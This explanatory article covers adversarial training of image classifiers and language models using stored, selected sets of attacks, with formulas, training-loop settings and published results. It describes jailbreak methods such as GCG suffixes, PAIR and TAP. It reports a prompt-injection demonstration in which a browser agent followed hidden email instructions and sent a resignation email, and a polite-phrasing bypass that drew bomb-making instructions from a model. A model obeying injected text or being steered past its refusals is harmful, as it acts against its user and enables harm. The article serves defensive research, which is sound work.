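# Adversarial training with a stored, selected set of attacks

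## What adversarial training is, and what a stored set of attacks changes

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers look for inputs on which the model fails, add them to the training data with the right answers, and train the model until it handles them correctly. An input that someone makes or searches for in order to cause a failure is an adversarial example, or attack. The model under attack is the target model, and the attacker can be a person, an algorithm or another model. In one version of the method, developers generate attacks at intervals, score each for how much the model could learn from it, and keep the most useful in a repository, a stored set that they train the model on repeatedly. Scoring takes effort, and is worthwhile only if the chosen attacks improve the model more than picking attacks at random or keeping them all would.

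The best-known early cases involved image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that a neural network classified correctly and altered the pixels so slightly that a person comparing the two versions sees no difference. In one series, the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, whatever it showed.

An attack on a language model is usually a prompt, or some text that the model reads while it works. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox during an internal demonstration. The target was a browser agent, a model that reads pages and acts on the user's behalf. The agent sent a resignation email to the user's chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the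 agent against attacks like this one. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents the automated search for attacks as a way to find and patch such weaknesses before real attackers exploit them.

### The min-max objective

The standard mathematical statement comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

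$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[A(\theta, x, y)\big], \qquad A(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is an input, say an image, and $y$ is its correct label. These pairs come from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ (in practice, the training set), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The perturbation $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, one number per pixel, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. The model's parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L$ is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and $A$ is the highest loss that any allowed change can produce on one input.

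The inner step, $\max$, attacks the model by holding its parameters fixed and searching for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer step, $\min$, adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on the attacks just found. If that average came close to zero, no allowed change would fool the model on typical inputs. This guarantee covers only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$. In image work, $\mathcal{S}$ usually limits how much each pixel can change, for example to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255.

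Nobody can solve the inner step exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it. The usual tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and drops the size, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls the image back inside the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended in many different places, but with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD finds inputs with about as high a loss as any gradient-based attack would find, but acknowledged that isolated inputs with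 higher loss could exist.

The justification for the outer step is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, which implies that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction for updating the parameters that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks do not meet the theorem's smoothness conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments. The theorem concerns the worst input for the *current* parameters, so it gives no such assurance for a stored attack that was worst for an earlier version of the model.

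### Storage came first

Szegedy and colleagues were storing attacks four years before that formula appeared. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the ordinary training data throughout. They continually replaced a random part of the pool with newly generated examples. The network's test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with weight decay alone (a penalty on large parameters) and about 1.3% for one trained with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training.

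The error rates were measured on ordinary, unaltered digits, so they reflect accuracy rather than resistance to attack. The researchers saw an improvement only when they also generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer inside the network, kept a separate pool for every layer, and used each pool to train the layers above. Most later repositories don't do this. The researchers also didn't score the examples, but removed them from the pools at random.

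Szegedy and colleagues compare their approach to hard-negative mining, an older computer vision technique with its own ways of caching difficult examples. Practitioners search the training set for examples to which the model wrongly gives a low probability, change the training data to emphasise them, and train again. Szegedy and colleagues instead created their hard examples by optimisation.

Adversarial examples were slow to build at first because the search relied on L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) says that this slow computation had made training on them impractical. The paper replaced the search with the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full allowed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss: $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x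 L(\theta,x,y)$. This was so fast that there was no reason to store the attacks. Half of the training loss came from clean images and half from attacks on the current model, which meant, in the paper's words, that "we continually update our supply of adversarial examples".

On MNIST, adversarial training cut the error rate under this attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% in one control run and 90.4% in another, so the benefit came from searching for hard inputs, not from added variety. Goodfellow and colleagues described their method as hard example mining among noisy inputs, though it no longer kept a pool of examples to mine.

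They also found that attacks made on the ordinary model still produced 19.6% errors on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than attacks made afresh on the trained model itself. This probably reflects how weak a one-step attack is, so it is limited evidence that stored attacks stay useful. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) showed that weakness in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, which applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection. At each training step their algorithm read 32 images, replaced 16 of them with one-step attacks on the current network, and updated the network once, storing nothing. With pixel changes of up to 8 levels, accuracy on one-step attacks rose from 27.2% to 74.5%. Accuracy on a multi-step attack of the same size was only 3.0%, against 1.8% without adversarial training, so training on fresh but weak attacks evidently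 gave almost no protection against stronger ones.

Mądry and colleagues succeeded with multi-step attacks by using PGD and much larger networks. Each time an image came up in training, they started the attack from a new random point. Their MNIST model kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried on it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 45.8% under the strongest attack and 87.3% on clean images. Plain adversarial training is this method of generating new attacks on the current model at every training step and keeping none of them. It is still the standard point of comparison in the image literature, and the standard complaint is still the amount of computation it needs. With the seven PGD steps used on CIFAR-10, each image needs seven gradient computations before the one that updates the model.

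### Why language models brought the pool back

Generating attacks takes far more computation for language models. A common automated attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful request. It then repeatedly uses gradients to find promising token swaps, tries a batch of them, and keeps those that make a compliant opening more likely. This lowers $-\log f_\theta(t \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $t$ is the compliant opening and $f_\theta(t \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $t$ given $x$.

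Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that one such attack takes 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters. Their training method, R2D2, therefore keeps 180 prompts in a persistent pool. Each training update draws 8 of them at random, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates, the algorithm resets a random 20% of the pool to keep it varied. Making all the attacks from scratch for the run's 500 updates would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours, whereas the whole run, including training, took 128.

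R2D2 has roughly the same design as the 2013 pool, with random draws, random replacement and no scores. The only real change is that R2D2 refreshes a stored attack before using it, so it falls between training on stored attacks and plain adversarial training.

Reusing an attack without refreshing it changes the objective. Suppose $\delta_{\text{old}}$ is an allowed perturbation found against an earlier version of the model. Then, whatever the current parameters are,

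$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta_{\text{old}},\, y)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The loss on a stored attack can equal the worst-case loss but never exceed it, so training can reduce a model's loss on the entire repository to nearly zero while the worst-case loss stays high. But storing attacks lets the developer generate each one once and use it many times. It also preserves a record of old failures that a current attacker may no longer be looking for.

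The gap is harder to close for text because $\mathcal{S}$ has no natural boundary. Mazeika and colleagues point out that an image attacker makes a small change that preserves the meaning of the input, whereas someone attacking a language model may write anything. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) attributes the poor generalisation of current methods partly to small, finite training sets that cover too little of natural language. Models trained this way still comply when someone translates a harmful request or rephrases it in the past tense. A repository is also a small, finite training set, so its coverage (the number of distinct kinds of failure it represents) matters at least as much as the strength of any single attack in it.

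Researchers usually measure the outcome as an attack success rate, which Mazeika and colleagues define for a single unwanted behaviour $b$ (the letter is changed here to keep it apart from the label $y$):

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, b\big)$$

There are $N$ attack prompts $x_i$. The model's reply to each, up to $T$ tokens long, is $f_T(x_i)$. The judge $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. A lower attack success rate is better for the defender. With the simple text-matching judges of earlier work, changing $T$ alone could shift the rate by up to 30%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things and do not support the conclusions people draw from them. Image papers more often report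 robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly.

### Three decisions that share the name "selection"

Most papers that promise to select adversarial examples are making one of three different decisions, and the savings differ in each case.

A developer can choose which inputs to attack before generating any attacks. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, compute each image's margin, the gap between the model's score for the correct class and its highest score for a wrong one. They run PGD on a quarter of each batch, favouring images with small margins, and train on the rest unaltered. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, favour images for which the model's output changes a lot after a harmless alteration such as a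 flip or a crop. Both methods reduce the computation needed to generate attacks, and neither requires a repository of stored attacks.

A developer can also select which finished attacks to keep. This doesn't save the work of generating them, but it saves training time and storage, and it can keep failed attempts out of the data. In *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), an attacker model writes prompts and a classifier estimates the probability that the target's reply is harmful. A prompt enters the dataset for safety training only if that probability reaches a threshold. (The attacker has a separate store for its own training, which takes every prompt and which the algorithm empties each time it retrains the target.) *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) applies the same kind of rule to attack detection in vehicle networks,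 training only on adversarial examples that score below a threshold, where a low score marks a challenging example.

Methods also differ in which stored attacks they replay. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, train an image classifier on one type of attack after another and rehearse earlier examples to prevent forgetting, the return of failures that training had already removed. They select both examples that seem typical of their class, because the model labels altered copies of them consistently, and examples that seem borderline, because it labels the copies inconsistently. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) follows a procedure from Howe and colleagues (2024) that adds newly found attacks to a persistent pool, then draws from the pool in a way that favours recent attacks and those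 with a high loss.

Industry descriptions can leave unclear whether a company is choosing which attacks to store or which to replay. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, says it trains its agents against its best automated attacker while "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail". That could be a rule for either decision or both. The difference matters because evidence about one decision may not apply to the other. For example, a finding that it is enough to attack a quarter of the images does not show that three quarters of a finished repository can be deleted.

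### What a selected set has to beat

The minimum test of a selection rule is to compare its set with a random set of the same size. Since the number of attacks is the same, a consistent difference has to come from the rule. The 2013 pool and R2D2 both choose at random, so designs like theirs are a natural control for anything more elaborate. A comparison with training on all the examples shows whether leaving some out did harm. A comparison with fresh attacks on the current model shows the effect of storing attacks, but it is fair only if both sides get the same amount of computation.

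The choice of baseline can change how a result looks. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues report 40.25% accuracy under attack for their margin rule, modestly above the 38.02% for attacking every image. Attacking a random quarter of the images gave 30.23%, and only this comparison shows that the rule's choice of images helps. In their experiment, attacking every image is the same condition as using fresh attacks, because the training loop stores nothing. With a repository, these become separate conditions, since a developer can train on every stored attack without generating new ones.

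## The training loop, step by step

A single loop covers all of these conditions, and a builder switches between them by changing its settings. The loop starts with a trained model, a set of ordinary training data and an empty repository:

```
repeat for each round:
    generate N candidates against the current model
    run each candidate on the model and judge whether it succeeded
    discard failed measurements, invalid attacks and near-duplicates
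    score the candidates that remain
    add the ones that the selection rule accepts to the repository
    while the repository holds more than C attacks, evict one
    repeat for T training updates:
        draw a share r of the batch from the repository
        fill the rest with ordinary data (in some versions, also fresh attacks)
        train the model on the batch
    re-run stored attacks on the new model and update their scores
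```

Working in rounds limits the computation spent on generating attacks. Generating them for language models takes a lot of computation because, as *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, many attacks have to evaluate a large number of candidates.

For a language model, the right response to an attack is usually a refusal. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) pairs the harmful answer that each successful attack produced with a short refusal, and trains the target to prefer the refusal. A model trained only on such pairs could learn to refuse everything, so Tava adds harmless requests, for which the target learns to prefer the original model's answer over a refusal.

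The discarding step keeps results caused by technical faults out of the repository. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, run almost the same sequence, but use it to train an attacker. If the target returns an empty reply or the judge's output is unreadable, their system counts the attack as a failure and leaves it out of training, so a server fault can't be counted as a success. They remove near-duplicates with MinHash, which compares compact fingerprints of texts to find those with mostly the same wording.

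The loop ends by re-running stored attacks because their scores go stale as the model changes. *COPA* (Sood, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) trains a model on successive types of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text the model processes) and recomputes the score of every stored attack at the start of each stage. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) updates only the scores of the attacks it has just replayed. This adds almost no work, since the model already answers each of those attacks four times for training.

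### Six settings

The interval $T$ is the number of training updates between searches for attacks. Yu and colleagues alternate between attacker and target every 15 updates. Mazeika and colleagues mention that Ge and colleagues (2023) generated new attacks only four times in a whole training run. A long interval saves computation, but towards its end the model is training on attacks found against a much older version of itself.

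The number of candidates per round, $N$, varies just as widely. Liu and colleagues generate 48, which is 12 attacks for each of 4 goals. Tava generates 3,072, in two batches of 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful behaviours, but trains the target on at most 64 of the successful ones. Between 17% and 34% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the run, which is roughly 530 to 1,030 in an average round, so most successful attacks were not used for training.

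The score can be as simple as pass or fail. Sood and colleagues use a margin:

$$m(x) = \log \pi(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x) - \log \pi(y_{\text{unsafe}} \mid x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to attack $x$, and both replies are already in the repository. A small or negative margin means that the model does not handle the attack reliably. The margin can be computed without generating a new reply or using a judge. Yu and colleagues instead estimate the chance that an attack still works as $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$, where $s$ and $f$ count its past successes and failures, with older results given less weight. An attack that has just entered the repository with one success and no failures scores 2/3.

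The selection rule is the method for choosing attacks based on their scores. Yu and colleagues add every new successful attack to the repository and select only when replaying or removing attacks. The capacity $C$ is the maximum number of attacks the repository can hold: 60 for Sood and colleagues, 180 for R2D2 and 4,000 for Yu and colleagues.

The last setting is the stored share $r$, the fraction of each batch that comes from the repository. If the rest is ordinary data, the expected loss on a batch is

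$$r\,L_{\text{stored}} + (1-r)\,L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

where each $L$ is the average loss on that kind of example. A builder can therefore get the same balance by weighting the two losses, as *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) does. Each batch in Yu and colleagues' loop has 32 stored attacks and 64 new prompts, so $r$ is one third. The attacker writes the new prompts from an equal pool of harmful and harmless requests. Adding the stored attacks means generating about 25% more replies per round.

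Together, these settings determine how often the model trains on each stored attack. With batches of $B$ examples and a full repository, the average is $rBT/C$ times per round. With Yu and colleagues' settings, this is $32 \times 15 / 4{,}000 = 0.12$, so at least 88% of a full repository would go unused in any one round, and what the model learned from it would depend mostly on the replay rule.

### Familiar methods as special cases

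| Method | Interval | Candidates per round | Score | Selection rule | Capacity | Stored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | One update | One per example in the batch | None | Use all once | Zero | Zero |
| One-off retraining on a fixed set | A single round | The whole set | None, or pass/fail | Fixed at the start | Size of the set | Constant |
| Randomly refreshed pool | Tens of updates | Enough to replace part of the pool | None | Random | Fixed | Random draws |
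| Keep-everything repository | Any | Many | Pass/fail | Keep every success | Unlimited | Draws from all |
| Selected repository | Any | More than it will use | Graded | Favour high scores | Usually fixed | Draws may follow scores |

The entries are typical values. *MAGIC* (2026) is similar to plain adversarial training but uses language models. An attacker model and a target take turns training, and the target learns from newly written attacks, none of which are stored for replay. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) is a clear example of one-off retraining. It trains a detector of machine-written code, attacks a random 10% of the training set, and fine-tunes the detector on a mixture of 70% original and 30% adversarial samples. If no attack on a sample succeeds, it keeps the altered version that came closest to succeeding.

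R2D2 refreshes its pool of attacks at random. Yun et al. store every prompt that passes their threshold and never remove any, and they retrain the target after every 1,000 steps of attacker training. Sood et al. and Yu et al. both store a selected set of attacks.

Any two rows of the table differ in several settings, so comparing two published methods rarely isolates the effect of selection.

Some attack repositories are not part of this loop. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, keep a growing store of past attacks and look up the two most similar to each incoming prompt. A small defence model reads these attacks and either blocks the prompt or writes a safety instruction to put before it. The target model's parameters never change, and adding attacks to the store can improve the defence without further training.

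### Two rounds with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. In each round, the builder generates 1,000 candidates and adds at most 40 attacks to the store, which has room for 50. Each round has 100 training updates, and every batch of 64 includes 16 stored attacks.

| Count | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Judged successes | 120 | 60 |
| Confirmed successes | 90 | 30 |
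| Distinct successes | 60 | 24 |
| Distinct and unlike anything stored | 60 | 20 |
| Added to the repository | 40 | 20 |
| Evicted | 0 | 10 |
| Repository size | 40 | 50 |
| Still working after retraining | 8 | 12 |

In round 1 the judge reports 120 successes. A closer check confirms 90 of them, and the other 30, a quarter of the total, are mistakes. The judge makes 30 more mistakes in round 2, but real successes are now rarer, so half of the reported ones are wrong. The confirmed success rate falls by two thirds between the rounds, from 9% to 3%, but a builder who relied on the judge alone would see a fall of only half.

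Removing repeats cuts the 90 confirmed successes to 60 distinct ones. Repeats give a failure more weight in training but don't cover any new failures. Real attackers can repeat themselves far more than this. Late in one experiment in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), between 83% and 88% of the attacks shared an opening. A thousand successes from such an attacker may teach the target little more than a few dozen would.

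The selection rule then picks 40 of the 60 attacks. The 20 rejected attacks are worth saving outside the repository so the builder can later compare the rule's selection with a random 40 drawn from the same 60.

After retraining, 8 of the 40 attacks still work. The other 32 failures look repaired, but the model has seen each attack about 40 times ($16 \times 100 / 40$) and may have memorised its wording. Testing for a broader repair requires attacks outside the training set. A single reply can also be misleading, because a language model may refuse an attack once and comply the next time. Yu and colleagues count a replayed attack as working if any of the model's four replies is unsafe.

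The second search finds 24 distinct successful attacks. Four resemble stored attacks, which suggests that the model learned to resist some wordings but still has the weakness behind them. The other 20 are new, and the builder adds them all, removing 10 of the 32 repaired attacks to make room. The repository now holds 8 attacks that still worked after the first retraining, 22 repaired ones and 20 new ones.

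After the second retraining, 12 stored attacks work: 4 of the 8 that still worked after the first, 5 of the 20 new ones, and 3 of the 22 that had looked repaired. Those 3 are cases of forgetting, and the builder can see them only because the repository kept some attacks that the model already resisted. The share of stored attacks that work has risen from 20% to 24%, but the repository's contents changed, so the rise doesn't mean the model got worse. Of the 30 attacks present both times, 8 worked after round 1 and 7 after round 2.

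### Why a success rate falls

The confirmed success rate of the search fell from 9% to 3%. The model changed between the two searches, and if the attacker also learns, so did the attacker. Let $R(a, m)$ be the success rate of round $a$'s attacker on model $m$, where model 0 is the original and model 1 has had one retraining. The change splits into two parts:

$$R(2,1) - R(1,0) = \underbrace{R(2,0) - R(1,0)}_{\text{change in the attacker}} + \underbrace{R(2,1) - R(2,0)}_{\text{change in the model}}$$

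To measure the missing number, $R(2,0)$, the builder needs to keep a copy of the original model and run the new attacker on it. If that attacker succeeds 9% of the time, it is as strong as before, and the whole fall is due to the change in the model. If it succeeds only 3% of the time, the attacker has become weaker, and the retraining has had no detectable effect on this measure. When the attacker is a fixed search procedure with a fixed budget, $R(2,0)$ equals $R(1,0)$ apart from chance, so this extra run is unnecessary.

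Both explanations occur in practice. Yu and colleagues tested attackers from the middle and the end of training on four fixed outside models. The average success rate of the attacker trained with the *MAGIC* method fell from 43.9% to 14.3%, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. Its success rate against its own training partner also fell, from 7.7% to 3.8%, which on its own would have suggested that the partner's defence had improved. Yu and colleagues' own attacker improved from 63.5% to 67.7% on the outside models, but succeeded only about 5% of the time against its partner at both points. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the contrast between the two attackers is large.

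In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to resist prompt injection, and studied the agent and the attacker separately by freezing one at a time. When both changed, attack success fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. When the set of attacks was fixed, it fell faster, from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, after which the agent had little left to learn from the set. When the agent was frozen, attack success rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. The attacker's search can evidently get stronger, so a stronger agent is the more likely reason for the fall when both changed. This evidence is indirect, because the attacker faced a different opponent in the frozen-agent run and may have developed differently.

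An attacker can become less useful for training even as it grows stronger against a frozen model. Tava tested every version of the attacker on a frozen copy of the target, and the attacker's success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points by the end of training across three runs. Over the same training, the variety of attacks on each behaviour, measured by the distance between their texts in a language model's numerical representation, fell to 61–63% of its original level.

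A rising success rate is just as ambiguous. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's success rate climbed from 51% to 76% over three rounds, while the target became safer against five attacks held out of training. The attacker got more replies past the judge, but their average score on StrongREJECT, a scale for how fully a reply serves a harmful request, dropped from 0.47 to 0.22. The success rate didn't reflect this drop because a pass-or-fail count gives vague and detailed replies the same weight.

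## Producing attacks and keeping them current

A builder first has to choose a source of attacks. The main options are gradient search, attacker language models and people. They differ in cost, in the variety of attacks they produce, and in how closely those attacks resemble what a real attacker would write.

Gradient search needs access to the target's parameters, which developers have for their own models. Mazeika and colleagues chose GCG to train R2D2 because they found it the most effective attack on robust models. It is also very slow, because every step tries hundreds of token swaps on the model. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) puts five GCG steps at about 2,570 passes through the model, and a complete attack at hundreds of thousands. A GCG attack is usually a harmful request followed by a string of gibberish,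 which few people would type. Because GCG attacks all share this form, a large collection of them may cover few kinds of failure.

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid most of this computation by altering embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a language model converts tokens into before processing them, instead of searching for text. Each attack takes ten small gradient steps and about 1/128 of the computation of an R2D2 attack. Training on these attacks made all the models they tested more resistant, on average, to attacks written in text, while a control run without attacks brought no gain. But the altered vectors don't generally correspond to any words, so a person can't read a stored attack or try it on another model.

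Even efficient gradient attacks can take up most of the computation in training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* attributes about two thirds of all computation to the attacker in a similar method, which alters the model's internal representations. The paper reduces this by running the attack on a smaller copy of the model. Removing a quarter of the neurons in certain layers of the copy saved about 20% of the computation per training step.

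An attacker language model usually only needs to send prompts to the target and read the replies. In PAIR, a widely used method, the attacker rewrites its prompt after reading each reply. TAP does the same but explores several lines of rewriting at once. Stochastic Few-Shot shows the attacker some of its earlier prompts as examples, favouring those that make the target more likely to give the harmful answer. These attackers write readable prose and need far fewer passes through the target than GCG. However, their attacks lack variety because they tend to settle on a few tricks that work, as Tava's attackers did.

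People are the most realistic attackers, but they are also the hardest to scale. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods for attacking AI systems, of which only 38 relied on people. The participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals and had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Attacks that take this long to collect are better candidates for storage than those a program can regenerate overnight.

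### How attacks go stale

An attack is stale if the model has since changed so much that the attack no longer works, or works much less well than a new one would. Training on a stale attack achieves little, because the model already gives the right answer and the loss is close to zero.

Stored attacks can stop working either because training repaired the weakness they exploited, as intended, or because an update broke the attack without repairing the weakness. A GCG suffix, for example, is tuned to the exact parameters of one version of the model, so a small update may break it even though a new search would find another suffix that works. A builder can't tell from the repository alone which of these happened.

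A builder can measure how quickly attacks lose effectiveness as the model trains. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) did this for image classifiers in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They saved a model after each of three consecutive epochs (passes through the training data), attacked the saved versions, and tried the attacks on the model from the following epoch. They compared the error rates and losses the attacks caused on the old and new versions, and all the ratios were above 0.93. Attacks made on separately trained models of the same design transferred less well.

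Because attacks last from one epoch to the next, a trainer can improve old ones instead of starting again from the clean image. Zheng and colleagues stored each image's perturbation and added one PGD step to it each epoch. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, the accumulated attack reached the same loss as a 12-step PGD attack started from scratch.

Training with one new step per epoch on top of the stored perturbation produced a model that kept 50.96% accuracy under attack, compared with 22.3% for one step from scratch and 47.07% for ten. This run took 134 minutes, while the run with ten fresh steps took 2,027, of which 1,813 were spent generating attacks. Reuse doesn't explain all of this fifteenfold reduction in time. When both methods took ten steps per image, Zheng and colleagues' method still needed only a third of the time, probably because of other differences such as the length of training.

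They ran into two difficulties that apply to any repository. First, the model changes drastically early in training, which makes perturbations from that period useless later, so on CIFAR-10 they discarded all of them every ten epochs and started again. They never needed to do this on MNIST. Second, image training usually crops and flips pictures at random, so a stored perturbation no longer lines up with its picture. Accuracy under attack was 42.55% when they ignored this and 50.96% when they realigned the perturbations. Stored prompts may have a similar problem if a developer changes the system prompt or other surrounding text, since an automated search tunes its attacks to a particular context.

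### R2D2 line by line

R2D2 applies the same idea to text. Mazeika and colleagues start from Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and proceed as follows:

1. Fill a pool with 180 test cases. Each consists of a prompt $x_i$ and a target string $t_i$, the compliant opening that the attack tries to force.
2. Draw 8 cases at random.
3. Improve each prompt with five GCG steps against the current model, and keep the improved version in the pool.
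4. Compute two losses on the 8 improved cases and a third on ordinary conversations.
5. Add the three losses together and update the model.
6. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool, or 36 cases.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop after 500 updates.

The losses on a single example are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t_i \mid x_i)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)$$

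$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log f_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $f_\theta(t \mid x)$ is again the probability that the model gives text $t$ in reply to prompt $x$. The away loss penalises the model for giving the compliant opening any probability. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 2.3, and if it is 0.01, the loss is only 0.01, so this term nearly vanishes once the attack stops working. The toward loss trains the model to reply with a fixed refusal, $t_{\text{refusal}}$. The last loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which $x$ is a harmless prompt from a collection of conversations called UltraChat and $y$ is its recorded answer. Like Tava's harmless requests, it keeps the model from refusing everything.

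R2D2 doesn't score its attacks, so it is as likely to draw an attack the model already resists as one that still works, and a reset can erase the most effective attack in the pool.

The settings also determine how stale the attacks become. With 8 draws from 180 cases per update, a case comes up every 22.5 updates on average, and five GCG steps then have to adapt it to all the changes in the model since the last draw. Over the run, the pool receives $500 \times 8 \times 5 = 20{,}000$ GCG steps. Allowing for the resets, that is about 40 steps for a typical prompt, whereas a complete GCG attack takes hundreds.

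### What the pool saves

The run uses test cases $500 \times 8 = 4{,}000$ times. Generating a fresh attack for each use, at 20 minutes per attack, would take about 1,330 GPU-hours, roughly ten times the 128 GPU-hours of the whole run (16 hours on eight GPUs). The two options aren't equivalent, though, because attacks that have had 40 steps are probably weaker than complete ones.

Xhonneux and colleagues report that their training needs 299 times less computation than R2D2, assuming that R2D2 runs for 2,000 updates with a batch size of 256. With the 500 updates and 8 cases that Mazeika and colleagues describe, R2D2's attacks need about 10 million passes through the model. That is only about 19 times the total that Xhonneux and colleagues give for their own run in this comparison.

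### What R2D2 achieved in 2024

GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the most resistant models until then. These are 2024 results on small models, but they are still useful because Mazeika and colleagues also tested R2D2 against attacks it had not trained on. The table gives attack success rates in per cent from their full results, and its GCG figures differ slightly from those above. Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it starts from the same base model as R2D2, and R2D2's training code builds on Zephyr's.

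| Attack | How it works | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient search for a suffix | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| Human jailbreaks | Fixed templates written by people | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves handwritten prompts | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | Attacker model imitates earlier prompts | 62.0 | 43.5 | 4.3 |
| PAIR | Attacker model rewrites its prompt | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
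| TAP | Attacker model explores a tree of rewrites | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

R2D2 lowered the success rate of every attack, but only slightly for PAIR and TAP, whose prompts are very different from GCG's. Part of the improvement has little to do with adversarial training, because Zephyr's developers hadn't trained it to avoid harmful answers, and it complied with about two thirds of harmful requests even without an attack.

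The R2D2 model complied with 14.2% of those plain requests but only 5.5% of requests with a GCG suffix, so adding the attack made it less likely to comply. It had probably learned to treat a gibberish suffix as a reason to refuse, which helps against GCG but not against an attacker who writes normal sentences.

Llama 2 7B Chat, which its developers had trained on several rounds of attacks written by people, resisted PAIR and TAP far better than R2D2 did, but resisted GCG less well. The source of the attacks may explain this difference, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the two models differ in many other ways.

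Xhonneux and colleagues found a related problem with the wording of requests. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". The polite form also got it to explain how to build a bomb. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse requests based on their grammar. MT-Bench, the test of general ability that Mazeika and colleagues used, didn't reveal this problem. R2D2 scored 6.0, not far below the 6.5 of a comparable model.

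*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that automated judges often do little better than chance on the replies that attacks produce, so small differences in the table may come from judge error. Such error is unlikely to explain the much wider gap between 5.5% and 60.8%.

### How often to refresh

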